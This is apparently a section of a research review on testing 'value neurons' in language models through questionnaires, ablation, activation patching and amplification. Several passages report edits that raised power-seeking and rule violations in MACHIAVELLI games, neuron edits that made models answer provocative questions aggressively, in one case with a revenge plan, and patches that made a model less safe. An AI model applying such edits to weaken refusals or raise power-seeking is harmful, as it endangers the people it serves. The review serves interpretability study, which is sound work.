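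Song and colleagues also compared four models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. Tuning changed both the questionnaire scores and the reply probabilities, but the two sets of changes were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of −0.10. A neuron edit could likewise raise a questionnaire score without making the model's advice express the value more.

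A model's ranking of values in abstract comparisons can differ from its ranking in dilemmas, and the size of the gap depends partly on whether the model has to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared the two rankings for 24 models and 16 values. When Llama-3.1-405B could answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the abstract comparisons, the correlation between its two rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made few clear choices. A forced choice can therefore make a weak or absent preference look definite.

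This caveat applies to *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), which used forced choices between two options and also reports that choices in context can depart from stated principles. It applies less to *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026), which compared stated values with dialogue that the models wrote and found a gap even when the models reasoned explicitly about what to do.

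### How a score can rise for the wrong reasons

An intervention can raise a judge's rating by filling the answer with words associated with the value. Han and colleagues instruct their judge to look at intentions and behaviour instead of keywords, but a judge may not follow this perfectly. This matters because some interventions make answers more repetitive. When they steered Qwen2.5-7B with the part of the prompted direction that doesn't overlap with the intrinsic one, only 34% of the three-word sequences in its English answers were distinct, compared with 65% for the intrinsic direction. The more repetitive answers about achievement frequently used words such as "achieve", "excellence" and "goal".

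Amplifying neurons in the same model didn't cause this problem. Between 69% and 74% of three-word sequences were distinct, depending on the group of neurons. Repeated sequences are easy to count, and the neuron edits did better by this measure.

Damage to the model can also distort a score. When Yu and Ananiadou removed neurons that every answer needed, the model appeared less biased. Fluency ratings catch some of this damage. Su and colleagues used such ratings to choose ValueLocate's threshold, but the ratings cover only clarity and correct language. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that their main evaluation neglects fluency, coherence, factual accuracy and logical reasoning. An edited model could therefore score highly on a value while giving well-written advice that makes no sense.

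General knowledge tests detect a different kind of damage, the loss of knowledge. Han and colleagues used the strongest steering that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by less than five percentage points. This limits that loss, but a model can pick correct options and still write repetitive prose.

The simplest false success on a questionnaire is an edit that shifts all of the model's answers towards one end of the scale. In one of Han and colleagues' experiments, steering Qwen2.5-7B with the intrinsic directions raised the average score for the target values from 2.92 to 5.35. An edit that made the model answer "very much like me" to every item would raise that score to 6, but it would do the same for every other value, including opposing ones such as power and universalism.

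For human respondents, researchers usually subtract each person's average over all items from the score for each value, so that an edit that raises every answer equally has no effect on the result. The averages that Han and colleagues report are evidently raw scores, so such an edit would raise them. Han, Choi and colleagues subtract the average and also reverse the order of the answer options, which reveals any preference for whichever option comes last.

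Scoring all ten values helps for the same reason and can also reveal value leakage. When Han, Choi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to prioritise benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11 points while its security score rose by 1.08. A test that scored only security would have suggested that the instruction was about security.

### Behaviour in a game

Researchers can also check whether an intervention changes what a model does in a task that doesn't ask about values. The MACHIAVELLI games are useful for this because they track how often a player seeks power or violates ethical norms. Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B with the directions for power and benevolence, and the table shows the changes relative to the unsteered model.

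| Direction added | Power-seeking | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Power, prompted | +11.3% | +12.3% |
| Power, intrinsic | +6.6% | +9.0% |
| Benevolence, prompted | −3.1% | −7.5% |
| Benevolence, intrinsic | −3.2% | −9.8% |

The experiment is good evidence that the directions affect more than questionnaire answers. The two values had opposite effects, which general damage to the model would not easily explain. A preference for one end of a rating scale can't explain the result, because the game has none. However, the changes are modest, and Han and colleagues report no comparison with random directions.

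The experiment changed whole directions in the residual stream, to which attention layers and thousands of MLP neurons contribute. Han and colleagues did not repeat it with the selected neurons, so the experiment does not show whether amplifying those neurons would make a model seek more power in the games.

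## Ablation: removing neurons and reading the effect

Ablation is the standard way to test whether the model relies on the neurons that a selection rule picks. The researcher replaces a neuron's activation with a value that carries no information about the current prompt, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and compares the model's score before and after. If the model's advice becomes less benevolent, the original advice depended on that neuron. Any further conclusion depends on the replacement value and on how later layers react.

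### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to zero, which removes everything it adds to the residual stream. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This keeps the neuron's usual contribution and removes only its response to the current prompt. Resampled ablation replaces the activation with the neuron's activation on another random prompt, and repeats this many times. It also tests the response to the current prompt, but uses only activations that the neuron really produces. An average may be a value that the neuron never takes, such as 1.5 for a neuron that is always at 0 or 3.

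In the four-neuron layer, the output along the value direction is 3.2 on the value prompt. The table shows how much of that output remains after ablating one neuron, with the two prompts as the reference set.

| Neuron ablated | Zero | Mean | Resampled (either prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 2.45 | 3.2 or 1.7 |
| B | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 or 2.6 |
| C | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| D | 3.4 | 2.95 | 3.2 or 2.7 |

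Under zero ablation, C contributes 0.8 units, more than B, although C does not distinguish the value from its opposite. D appears to work against the value, because removing it raises the output, yet D accounts for 0.5 of the 2.6-unit gap between the prompts. The zero-ablation figures are correct, since C does supply 0.8 of the 3.2 units. But most claims about value neurons are about how a model's response changes when a value is at stake, and mean ablation tests that better.

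Researchers can avoid much of this problem by ablating on both prompts and measuring the gap between the two results. Setting A to zero leaves 1.2 on the value prompt and 0.1 on the opposite one, a gap of 1.1. Setting A to its mean leaves 2.45 and 1.35, again a gap of 1.1. Zeroing C leaves the gap at 2.6, so C has no measured effect on it under either method. In a real model the two methods agree only roughly, because later layers don't respond in proportion to changes in their input.

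Mean ablation also has a weakness, because its result depends on the reference set. If the set contained only value prompts, A's mean would be 2.0 and ablating A would not change the output. If it contained only opposite prompts, the mean would be 0.5 and the output would fall to 1.7.

Setting a neuron to zero doesn't always switch it off. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) deactivates neurons associated with particular languages by setting them to −1 in Llama-3.1-8B and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, because zero did not produce the required effect. Negative values make sense if these neurons are normally negative when their language is absent. But trying lower and lower values until the output changes is a poor test of whether the model needs a neuron, since a large enough change to almost any neuron will affect the output.

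### Whether deactivation can test a value neuron

Su and colleagues reject ablation for value neurons. They write that earlier studies tested neurons by deactivating them, but that deactivation would be meaningless for values. Their reasoning is probably that a value has two opposing sides, and switching a neuron off doesn't select either one. Ablating a knowledge neuron can also be tested by checking whether the model stops giving a correct answer, but values have no correct answer to check.

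A model's advice can be scored for a value such as benevolence. If the score drops from 4 out of 5 to 3 when some neurons are ablated, then ablating them made the advice less benevolent by that measure. ValueLocate's editing rule also uses zero ablation, since it sets the positive activations of opposing neurons to zero.

Ablation tests whether the model depends on a neuron in its ordinary operation. Amplification can't replace this test because it only shows that a neuron can push the output towards the value, as with neuron C under NeVA's edit. A neuron that barely activates on everyday questions might still have a strong effect when forced to a high activation.

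Removing neurons that favour a value may show little if the model already barely expresses that value. Without editing, Llama-3-8B prioritised achievement in only 6% of Yang and colleagues' test questions, so removing the neurons that favour achievement could lower that figure by at most 6 percentage points. It then makes more sense to ablate the neurons that oppose the value and see whether the figure rises, or to use prompts that instruct the model to express the value.

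### Moral neurons set to zero

Schacht and Lanquillon (2025), in *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits*, ablated the neurons they selected. Their 240 pairs of moral and immoral statements covered six domains. Care and sanctity had the largest sets of neurons, while fairness and loyalty had smaller ones.

The ablation is especially important because the selection rule lets many neurons through by chance, since it only requires a neuron to favour the moral statement in 55 to 60% of pairs. If the pairs divide equally among the domains, each domain has 40. A neuron with no preference would favour the moral statement in at least 22 of 40 pairs (55%) about 32% of the time, and in at least 24 (60%) about 13% of the time. The rule also requires a minimum difference in activation, which removes some of these neurons but probably not all.

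*Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, the researchers' summary of the study, describes how they set the selected neurons to zero while the model answered each prompt. They then scored the normal and ablated answers with a linear probe they had trained to separate moral from neutral content using the model's last layer. In some models, ablating the care neurons made answers to ethically charged prompts less empathetic and more neutral or apathetic. Raising the activations of some of the same neurons occasionally made answers more empathetic. General damage to the model would not easily explain changes in both directions, so this is reasonable evidence that the neurons influence the tone of the answers.

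Schacht and Lanquillon's conclusion that the results support discrete sub-circuits for moral outputs goes further than the evidence. Zero ablation makes neurons like C look important even though they contribute equally to every answer. The probe separates moral from neutral content rather than moral from immoral, so it may score a cruel answer as high as a kind one, and a bland or garbled answer low. The summary gives no effect sizes and describes no comparison with random neurons. Some sanctity neurons also overlap with punctuation, as one would expect if part of the selection had little to do with morality.

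### How later layers respond

Ablating a neuron changes the input to every later layer, and the later layers' response can offset the loss. In the earlier example with neuron E, B adds 0.6 to the logit margin, but zeroing B raises the margin by 0.3 because E then subtracts 0.9 less. The 0.6 is B's direct effect, which doesn't pass through other components. Ablation measures B's total effect, which has the opposite sign here.

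In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found large differences between direct and total effects in Chinchilla 7B, which has 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player is known for. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the word the model had ranked first. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation might also disrupt later layers.

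Later layers reacted in two ways. In some examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after an earlier one was ablated. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading word, lowered it less. Both reactions were strongest in the middle of the model, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues therefore point out that a weak ablation effect is poor evidence that a component is unimportant.

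They ablated whole layers, which is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, resampled single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, on ordinary text. They define the effect as follows:

self-repair = change in the correct word's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

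Part of the self-repair came from rescaling rather than from backups. Before the final step, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so the division enlarges whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. Zero ablation can distort the length most. In one head followed only by this rescaling step, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct word even though the head had been supporting that word. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the rescaling factor fixed.

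Another part of the self-repair came from single MLP neurons that stopped cancelling the head's output. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. If ablating the head also silences the neuron, the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the remaining 0.7x counts as self-repair. In Llama-7B, for one head on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the loss in more than 40% of cases. The neurons that did this varied with the prompt.

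Neurons that cancel earlier outputs also make it harder to select value neurons. Because such a neuron responds to what previous layers have written, it may appear to oppose a particular value when it actually dampens any strong signal.

### Every ablation as a dose

More recent evidence suggests that self-repair, a model's apparent compensation for an ablated component, occurs because later components oppose earlier ones all the time, and an ablation only reveals this. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the output of every layer on about 100,000 tokens without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's output. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, whereas it would be very close to zero for unrelated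 vectors with that many dimensions. Interventions also showed that a layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, apply a similar idea to single neurons. They start from a pair of prompts that call for opposite answers. Let a be the neuron's activation on the current prompt and a′ its activation on the partner prompt. Write m for the midpoint of the two and Δ for a′ − a. Replacing the activation with any value v then gives the neuron a dose:

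λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, so it no longer indicates which prompt the model was given. A dose of −1 sets it to its value on the opposite prompt.

The formula explains the odd results of zero ablation in the four-neuron layer. On the value prompt, zeroing B gives a dose of −1, which is a full swap. Zeroing A gives −1.67, which moves A further than the opposite prompt would. Zeroing D gives +1.8, which pushes its activation further in the value-prompt direction, so the output rises. C has no dose because its activation is the same on both prompts. Mean ablation gives A, B and D a dose of 0.

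In real data, mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference set is balanced, but a pair with a small Δ can receive a very large dose. The largest that Ahmad and colleagues found had a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set gives a dose of roughly +1 or −1, with about equal probability. ValueLocate's suppression of opposing neurons can also produce very large doses. If such a neuron averages 1.0 on value prompts and 1.1 on reversed ones, setting it to zero on a value prompt changes its activation by ten times the difference that led to its selection.

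For their experiments, the team asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. The true and false versions of each statement differed only in one attribute. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Swapping in their activations from the partner statement removed between 53% and 57% of the logit margin between "true" and "false" words. The researchers then set these core neurons to a series of doses and measured how much each of 81 downstream units, many of them MLP neurons, contributed to the verdict. For most units the contribution followed a straight line:

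contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ is a fixed slope. Units with a positive slope, called relays, pass the core's signal on, while units with a negative slope, called counterweights, oppose the signal only while it is present. Of the 81 units, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays and 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ fairly well.

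Neuron E is a counterweight to B in this sense. Its contribution, measured in the same way by swapping in its activation from the partner prompt, is −0.9λ. When an ablation takes B from +1 to 0, E's contribution goes from −0.9 to 0. E's slope stays the same, though someone who looked only at the ablated model might think E had begun to compensate for the loss of B.

This account explains several earlier findings differently. It fits well with Rushing and Nanda's cancelling neurons and with the late MLP layers that suppress the leading word. Ahmad and colleagues extend it to the best-known case of apparent backups, a group of attention heads in GPT-2 Small that help complete a sentence with the correct name out of two. Of the ten heads they could test, seven followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. In their four larger models, the rescaling step explained at most 4.5% of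 the response they checked, far less than the 30% estimated for single heads.

The evidence is good for the verdict task, but it doesn't show that true backups are rare. The team chose the 81 units because their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. A component that stays inactive until another fails could easily be missing from that list, and the team says the results don't rule out such components elsewhere. The experiments also measured only one word at one position. Advice that expresses benevolence over several paragraphs may not depend on two neurons, or on a signal that varies along a single line.

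### Null results and large effects

If ablating a neuron has no measured effect, the model doesn't need that neuron for those prompts while everything else is intact, but the neuron may still contribute to the output. A component that was opposing the neuron may have weakened its opposition by about as much as the neuron had contributed, or a backup component may have taken over. The neuron's activation may already have been close to the replacement value on those prompts. A judge that gives whole-number ratings can also miss a small shift that a logit margin would show.

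Measuring the neuron's direct effect can help separate these cases. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is near zero, later components are probably offsetting the neuron. If both are near zero, the neuron is more likely to be irrelevant, although it could still be a dormant backup.

A large effect shows that the output depends on the neuron, but many other outputs may depend on it too. In an extreme example from *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking three units in a model with 72 billion parameters raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by up to 20 orders of magnitude. A model this damaged would fail any test, including one of benevolence. The researchers call the units neurons and count over 1.1 billion of them, far more than the MLP neurons that a model of this size could contain, so their definition must be broader. The damage also appeared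 abruptly as the researchers masked more of the critical units, so a mild effect from removing one neuron does not guarantee that removing a second will be harmless.

Ablations of value neurons need at least two comparisons. Scores on unrelated tasks show whether the ablation caused general damage, as it did for the neurons that Yu and Ananiadou found to be necessary for arithmetic. Ablating random neurons shows how much the value score would change whichever neurons were removed. The random neurons should come from the same layers and be about as active, or the comparison will be biased towards the selected neurons. Liga and colleagues compared each mean-ablated list of neurons with ten random lists of similar activity.

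### Ablating groups and searching for backups

Ablating neurons one at a time can miss a contribution that several of them share. Suppose the toy model gives advice that expresses the value whenever the layer's output along the value direction is above 1. The output on the value prompt is 3.2, and zeroing any single neuron leaves at least 1.2, so the advice never changes. Zeroing A and B together leaves 0.6, and zeroing A and C leaves 0.4, so removing either pair changes the advice. A researcher who tested only single neurons would conclude that the model needs none of them.

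Backups make the problem worse. Suppose the example also has a neuron F that contributes 1 unit only when the rest of the output falls below 2. Ablating F alone has no effect, because it is inactive. Once A is set to zero, F raises the output from 1.2 to 2.2, so ablating F now has an effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for backups by removing a set of components known to be important, then ranking the others by how much their ablation effects have grown. The paper also proves that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. On the GPT-2 task with two names, the method recovered the heads that earlier work had identified as backups. A counterweight's effect can also change when its target is removed, so growth in the ablation effect doesn't by itself show that a component was dormant.

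The most careful design for finding such groups among single neurons comes from another field. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for neurons that make models refuse harmful requests, in models that accept both text and images. Their procedure would carry over to values with a suitable score:

1. Use a probe and differences in activation to reduce about a million units to between 1,800 and 2,300 candidates.
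2. Replace each candidate's activation with its mean over harmless requests, and measure how much the probability of a refusal falls across 250 harmful ones.
3. Do the same for 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, with more of them from layers that have more candidates.
4. Express each candidate's effect as its distance from the controls' average, in units of the controls' standard deviation, and convert this to a p-value.
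5. Correct for the number of tests, and keep the neurons that pass.
6. Hold those neurons at their means and repeat the whole search, for three rounds in all.

The correction is needed because, with 2,000 useless neurons and the usual 5% cut-off, about 100 would pass by chance. Li and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted neurons at or below 5% by tightening the cut-off according to how many neurons pass. If 80 out of 2,000 pass, the cut-off is 0.05 × 80 / 2,000, or 0.2%. A sample of 300 control neurons is too small to measure a probability that low, so the researchers assume that the controls' effects follow a normal distribution. If a few ordinary neurons have very large effects, as the fragile units in the 72-billion-parameter model suggest, too many candidates will pass.

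In the first round of the search, the team found only 38% to 78% of the neurons it eventually accepted, depending on the model. In one model, it found 76 neurons in the first round, 22 in the second and 7 in the third. Li and colleagues interpret the neurons found later as backups that the first group had hidden. Some may instead be counterweights, or neurons that matter only because the model is already in an unusual state.

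For values, the reference set in the second step would have to be chosen carefully. A mean over harmless requests carries the signal that the request is harmless, so using it is closer to a full swap than to a neutral replacement. The equivalent for benevolence would be a mean over prompts that call for indifference. This gives a stronger test than a mean over both kinds of prompt, but the result then reflects both removing one signal and adding its opposite.

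Even the right group of neurons may explain only part of a behaviour. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* examines direct preference optimisation, a training method that teaches a model to favour some answers over others. One explanation of how it makes models less toxic was that it switches off the most toxic MLP neurons. Ablating those neurons showed that this explanation was incomplete. Measured by each neuron's contribution along a toxicity direction, the deactivated toxic neurons accounted for only 31.8% of the reduction. Training had also added signals that pushed against toxicity. Ablating only the neurons aligned with toxicity would have missed these signals, just as ablating only the neurons that favour a value would miss those that suppress its opposite.

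## Patching and amplification: replacing or scaling activations

In activation patching, the researcher copies a neuron's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how far the answer shifts toward the first run's answer. This replaces the neuron's information about the current prompt with information about a different one, whereas ablation only removes it. Amplification scales up the neuron's own activation. The main value-neuron studies test the neurons they select by scaling or suppressing activations, so most of the evidence on patching comes from related behaviours such as refusing harmful requests or writing toxic text.

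### Patching a moral minimal pair

Take the prompts "Stealing to save lives is" and "Stealing for personal gain is", and suppose the logit margin of "acceptable" over "wrong" is 2 on the first and −1 on the second. To find out how much of this gap of 3 passes through some chosen neurons, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on both prompts, and record the neurons' activations and the two margins.
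2. Run the first prompt again with the activations from the second prompt in those neurons, and let the rest of the model compute as usual.
3. Express the change in the margin as a share of the gap.

share = (original margin − patched margin) / (original margin − opposite margin)

If the patched margin is 1.4, the share is (2 − 1.4) / 3, or 20%. The two prompts need to line up token by token to make clear which activation replaces which. Patching only the last token avoids this problem but misses anything the neurons contributed at earlier tokens, such as "gain".

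In the four-neuron layer, the output along the value direction is 3.2 on the value prompt and 0.6 on the opposite one. The table shows the output after patching one neuron.

| Neuron patched | Opposite activation copied into the value prompt | Value activation copied into the opposite prompt | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | 2.1 | 58% |
| B | 2.6 | 1.2 | 23% |
| C | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0% |
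| D | 2.7 | 1.1 | 19% |

Patching C changes nothing because its activation is the same on both prompts, although setting it to zero removed 0.8 units. The main advantage of patching over zero ablation is that it filters out neurons that contribute equally to both prompts, perhaps by processing their grammar.

### Whether the neurons are needed and whether they are enough

Copying activations from the opposite prompt into the original prompt tests whether the model needs the neurons' usual activations to give its original answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether those activations are enough to produce that answer on the opposite prompt. The two tests give the same shares in the table only because the layer sums its neurons' contributions.

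The two directions of patching give different results when the answer depends on a threshold. Suppose again that the model's advice expresses the value whenever the output is above 1. Copying A, B or D into the opposite prompt raises the output above 1, so any one of them is sufficient. None of them is necessary, because the output on the value prompt stays above 1 whichever one the researcher patches. If the threshold is 3 instead, all three neurons are necessary and none is sufficient alone. A researcher who patched in only one direction could therefore call the same neuron decisive or irrelevant, depending on a threshold that has nothing to do with the neuron.

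Shares can also be negative. If the later neuron E from the attribution example is present and counteracts B's output, the gap shrinks to 1.7 and B's share becomes −18%, because removing B's signal also removes E's stronger counteracting effect.

### Patching whole answers

Advice about a career can run to hundreds of tokens. Once a patch changes one of them, the two runs are producing different texts, and their activations no longer correspond. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, solved this with dynamic activation patching, which copies between two models instead of two prompts. One model had learned to follow instructions. The other was the same model after further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) to avoid harmful answers. For every token of the answer, the method repeats three steps:

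1. Run the safety-trained model on the text so far, and record the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the other model on the same text with those activations in place of its own.
3. Add the token that the patched model predicts to the text.

Chen and colleagues ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between the two models and patched the top 20,000. That was 5.7% of the neurons in Llama-2-7B, 4.4% in Mistral-7B and 2.9% in Gemma-7B. They used a separate model to score the answers for harm, and they report that patching restored over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance.

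This figure apparently compares the final scores, so it includes safety that the model already had before patching. Gemma scored −8.2 before patching, −12.6 after it and −13.6 with safety training (lower is safer). Patching therefore closed 81% of the gap for Gemma, compared with 97% for Mistral and 102% for Llama. On three other sets of harmful requests, it closed between 67% and 104% of the gap. It closed only about two thirds when the team patched the original models, which had not learned to follow instructions.

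Chen and colleagues used a training method that leaves the model's weights alone and learns a scaling factor for each MLP activation, which partly determined where they could find the effect. Copying every MLP neuron's activation from the safety-trained model into the instruction-following one should therefore reproduce the safety-trained model exactly. The informative result is that 3% to 6% of the neurons account for most of the effect. Patching equal numbers of random neurons in the same layers had no effect, but this control is weaker than it seems because the team had selected the neurons that changed most, so patching random ones altered the model much less.

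The name "safety neurons" may also be too narrow. About 15,000 of the neurons appeared again when Chen and colleagues trained a model to be helpful instead of safe. Copying these neurons' activations from the helpful Llama model into the safe one made it more helpful and less safe. Training for other goals, such as reasoning, changed largely different neurons, so the overlap seems to be mainly between safety and helpfulness.

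A researcher could also apply the loop to values by running the model once with an instruction to prioritise benevolence and once without it, and copying activations between the runs only while the model writes its answer. This would test how much of the instruction's effect on expressed benevolence passes through a given set of value neurons.

### Toxic neurons and the effect of training

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested a much smaller set of neurons. Their paper is a later version of *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, so the two are not independent evidence. If DPO worked mainly by dampening a few toxic neurons, setting those neurons to their post-DPO activations in the original model should reduce its toxicity about as much as DPO does.

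The team used 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. In each of four models, they chose the 256 neurons whose output weights were most similar to a toxicity probe. This is essentially NeVA's selection rule. Patching these neurons produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

The rest of the effect was spread across very many neurons. After training, slightly more than half of all neurons pushed less towards toxicity than before, and the others pushed more. Yang, Sondej and colleagues divided the neurons that pushed less into four groups, according to whether a neuron's output weight pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative. They then patched the groups cumulatively. In Llama-3.1-8B, each group contains about 60,000 neurons.

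| Neurons patched in Llama-3.1-8B | Toxicity score | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0% |
| The 256 most toxic neurons | 0.488 | 3% |
| Group 1: towards toxicity, positive activation | 0.488 | 3% |
| Group 1 plus away from toxicity, negative activation | 0.465 | 12% |
| The same plus towards toxicity, negative activation | 0.391 | 41% |
| All four groups | 0.278 | 85% |

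Patching all four groups achieved 94% of DPO's reduction in Gemma, 117% in Mistral and 121% in GPT-2 Medium. Some success was likely, because the groups contain every neuron that moved in the right direction and none that moved in the wrong one. The experiment is better evidence that the effect is spread across many neurons than that these four groups are natural parts of the model.

The table also gives a reason not to dismiss the 256 toxic neurons. Patching group 1 alone reduced toxicity no more than patching them did, though group 1 has more than 200 times as many neurons. The last group added to the patch accounted for over 40% of the reduction, though it is no larger than the others. Evidently, the effect of patching one group depends on which others are already patched, as in a model with a threshold. All of these patches test whether changing a set of neurons is enough to reduce toxicity.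 To test whether the reduction in the trained model depends on the change in the toxic neurons, one could restore their old activations and measure how much toxicity returns.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues also used each neuron's average activation over all prompts and tokens, which removes its response to the particular text. Chen and colleagues copied activations token by token. This difference and the different training methods make the two sets of results hard to compare directly. The results are still compatible, because a few hundred neurons can be far too few to explain a trained behaviour even if 20,000 account for most of it. For value neurons, a claim about "a small share" of neurons is therefore much safer than a claim about a handful.

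### What amplification can show

Multiplying C's activation by 7 on the opposite prompt raises the layer's output from 0.6 to 5.4, well above the 3.2 that the value prompt produces. Patching C had no effect. These results are consistent because amplification tests whether a neuron can influence the answer, whereas patching tests whether the difference between the two prompts passes through it.

Large factors make the result still harder to relate to normal operation. Han and colleagues used a factor of 7 in Qwen2.5-7B, whereas NeVA's usual setting multiplies by at most 1.9. With a factor of 7, a neuron that ranges from −1 to 4 on ordinary text would range from −7 to 28. Later layers were trained on the smaller values and may respond quite differently to the larger ones. When one contribution to the residual stream becomes very large, the rescaling step before each layer also shrinks everything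 else in the stream.

Small changes to many neurons avoid extreme activations. Yang, Sondej and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by 1% each, always away from toxicity. The toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO. However, the model's overlap with real Wikipedia text, a rough measure of language quality, fell from 0.225 to 0.196, whereas DPO lowered it only to 0.221. The experiment shows that changing these neurons together can influence toxicity, but not that the model normally does so.

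Amplification can also appear stronger or weaker depending on where researchers measure its effect. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) strengthened and suppressed neurons that respond selectively to the Big Five personality traits. This moved the model's internal representations of the traits quite reliably. The labels the model generated often shifted in the intended direction too, but less strongly, and other traits often changed with them. A probe inside the model may therefore show a clear effect when the generated text has hardly changed.

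### Aggression from raising neurons and from silencing them

Research on aggression gives the clearest example of these difficulties. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) ran four chat models on a million aggressive texts and a million friendly ones, and selected the neurons whose activation frequency differed most between the two sets. They then edited 1% to 10% of neurons in various layers, either setting each neuron to zero ("masking") or holding it at its average on the aggressive texts ("activation"). The models answered 75 provocative questions, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was aggressive or harmful.

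| Model | Aggressive answers, unedited | Highest share after any edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 15% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1% | 5% |

The last column gives the worst result from dozens of combinations of layers, methods and numbers of neurons, so it exaggerates the typical effect. The rise for Phi is about three extra answers, but the rise for Qwen is much too large to dismiss in this way.

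Qwen reached 36% when Lee and colleagues set neurons to zero, and holding neurons at their aggressive average also produced peaks above 29%. The first result is surprising because, if the selected neurons simply pushed the model towards aggression, silencing them should have made it less aggressive. One possible reason is the selection score, which is the same for a neuron active mostly on aggressive texts and one active mostly on friendly texts. Lee and colleagues mention both kinds but don't make clear whether their experiments separated them. Some of these neurons might also help the model recognise an aggressive request, so that it fails to refuse when they are silent. An unedited chat model refuses most such questions, and many kinds of disturbance might interfere with refusal. Lee and colleagues describe no comparison with random neurons, which would have tested this last possibility.

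Their activation edit also failed when it covered too many neurons. With 5% of its neurons held at their aggressive averages, Qwen wrote an organised plan for revenge, but with 10% it produced only repeated punctuation and line breaks. Measured aggression then fell, because the judge's instructions counted incoherent but harmless text as acceptable. Each neuron was held at an average level taken from real text, but real text doesn't hold thousands of neurons at those levels on every token, and the combination broke the model. Keeping each activation within its usual range therefore doesn't guarantee coherent output.

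*SEDATE* (2026) uses aggression neurons partly as a detector. Its method finds a core set of these neurons that several languages share and monitors them while the model writes. Depending on the strength of the signal, it leaves the model alone, edits it or replaces the answer with a standard refusal. The edit both suppresses neurons and adds a direction to the residual stream, so a reduction in aggression would not show what the neurons do by themselves.

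### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Patching uses activations from real runs, but it can create combinations that never occur naturally. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can mislead researchers when they patch a subspace instead of whole neurons. In the simplest case, the subspace is a single direction, which may involve many neurons. The researcher treats a layer's activations as one vector and copies only its component along that direction.

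Their toy network has three neurons and returns its input x unchanged. The activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The first neuron varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected but dormant, since it is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along a direction that combines the first two neurons equally, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The variation in the disconnected neuron has activated the dormant one, so this direction appears to carry the input even though neither neuron normally contributes to the output.

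An MLP layer can have many such directions because it has more neurons than its output has coordinates. In Llama-3.1-8B, 14,336 neurons write to 4,096 coordinates, so the activations can change along at least 10,240 independent directions without affecting the layer's output.

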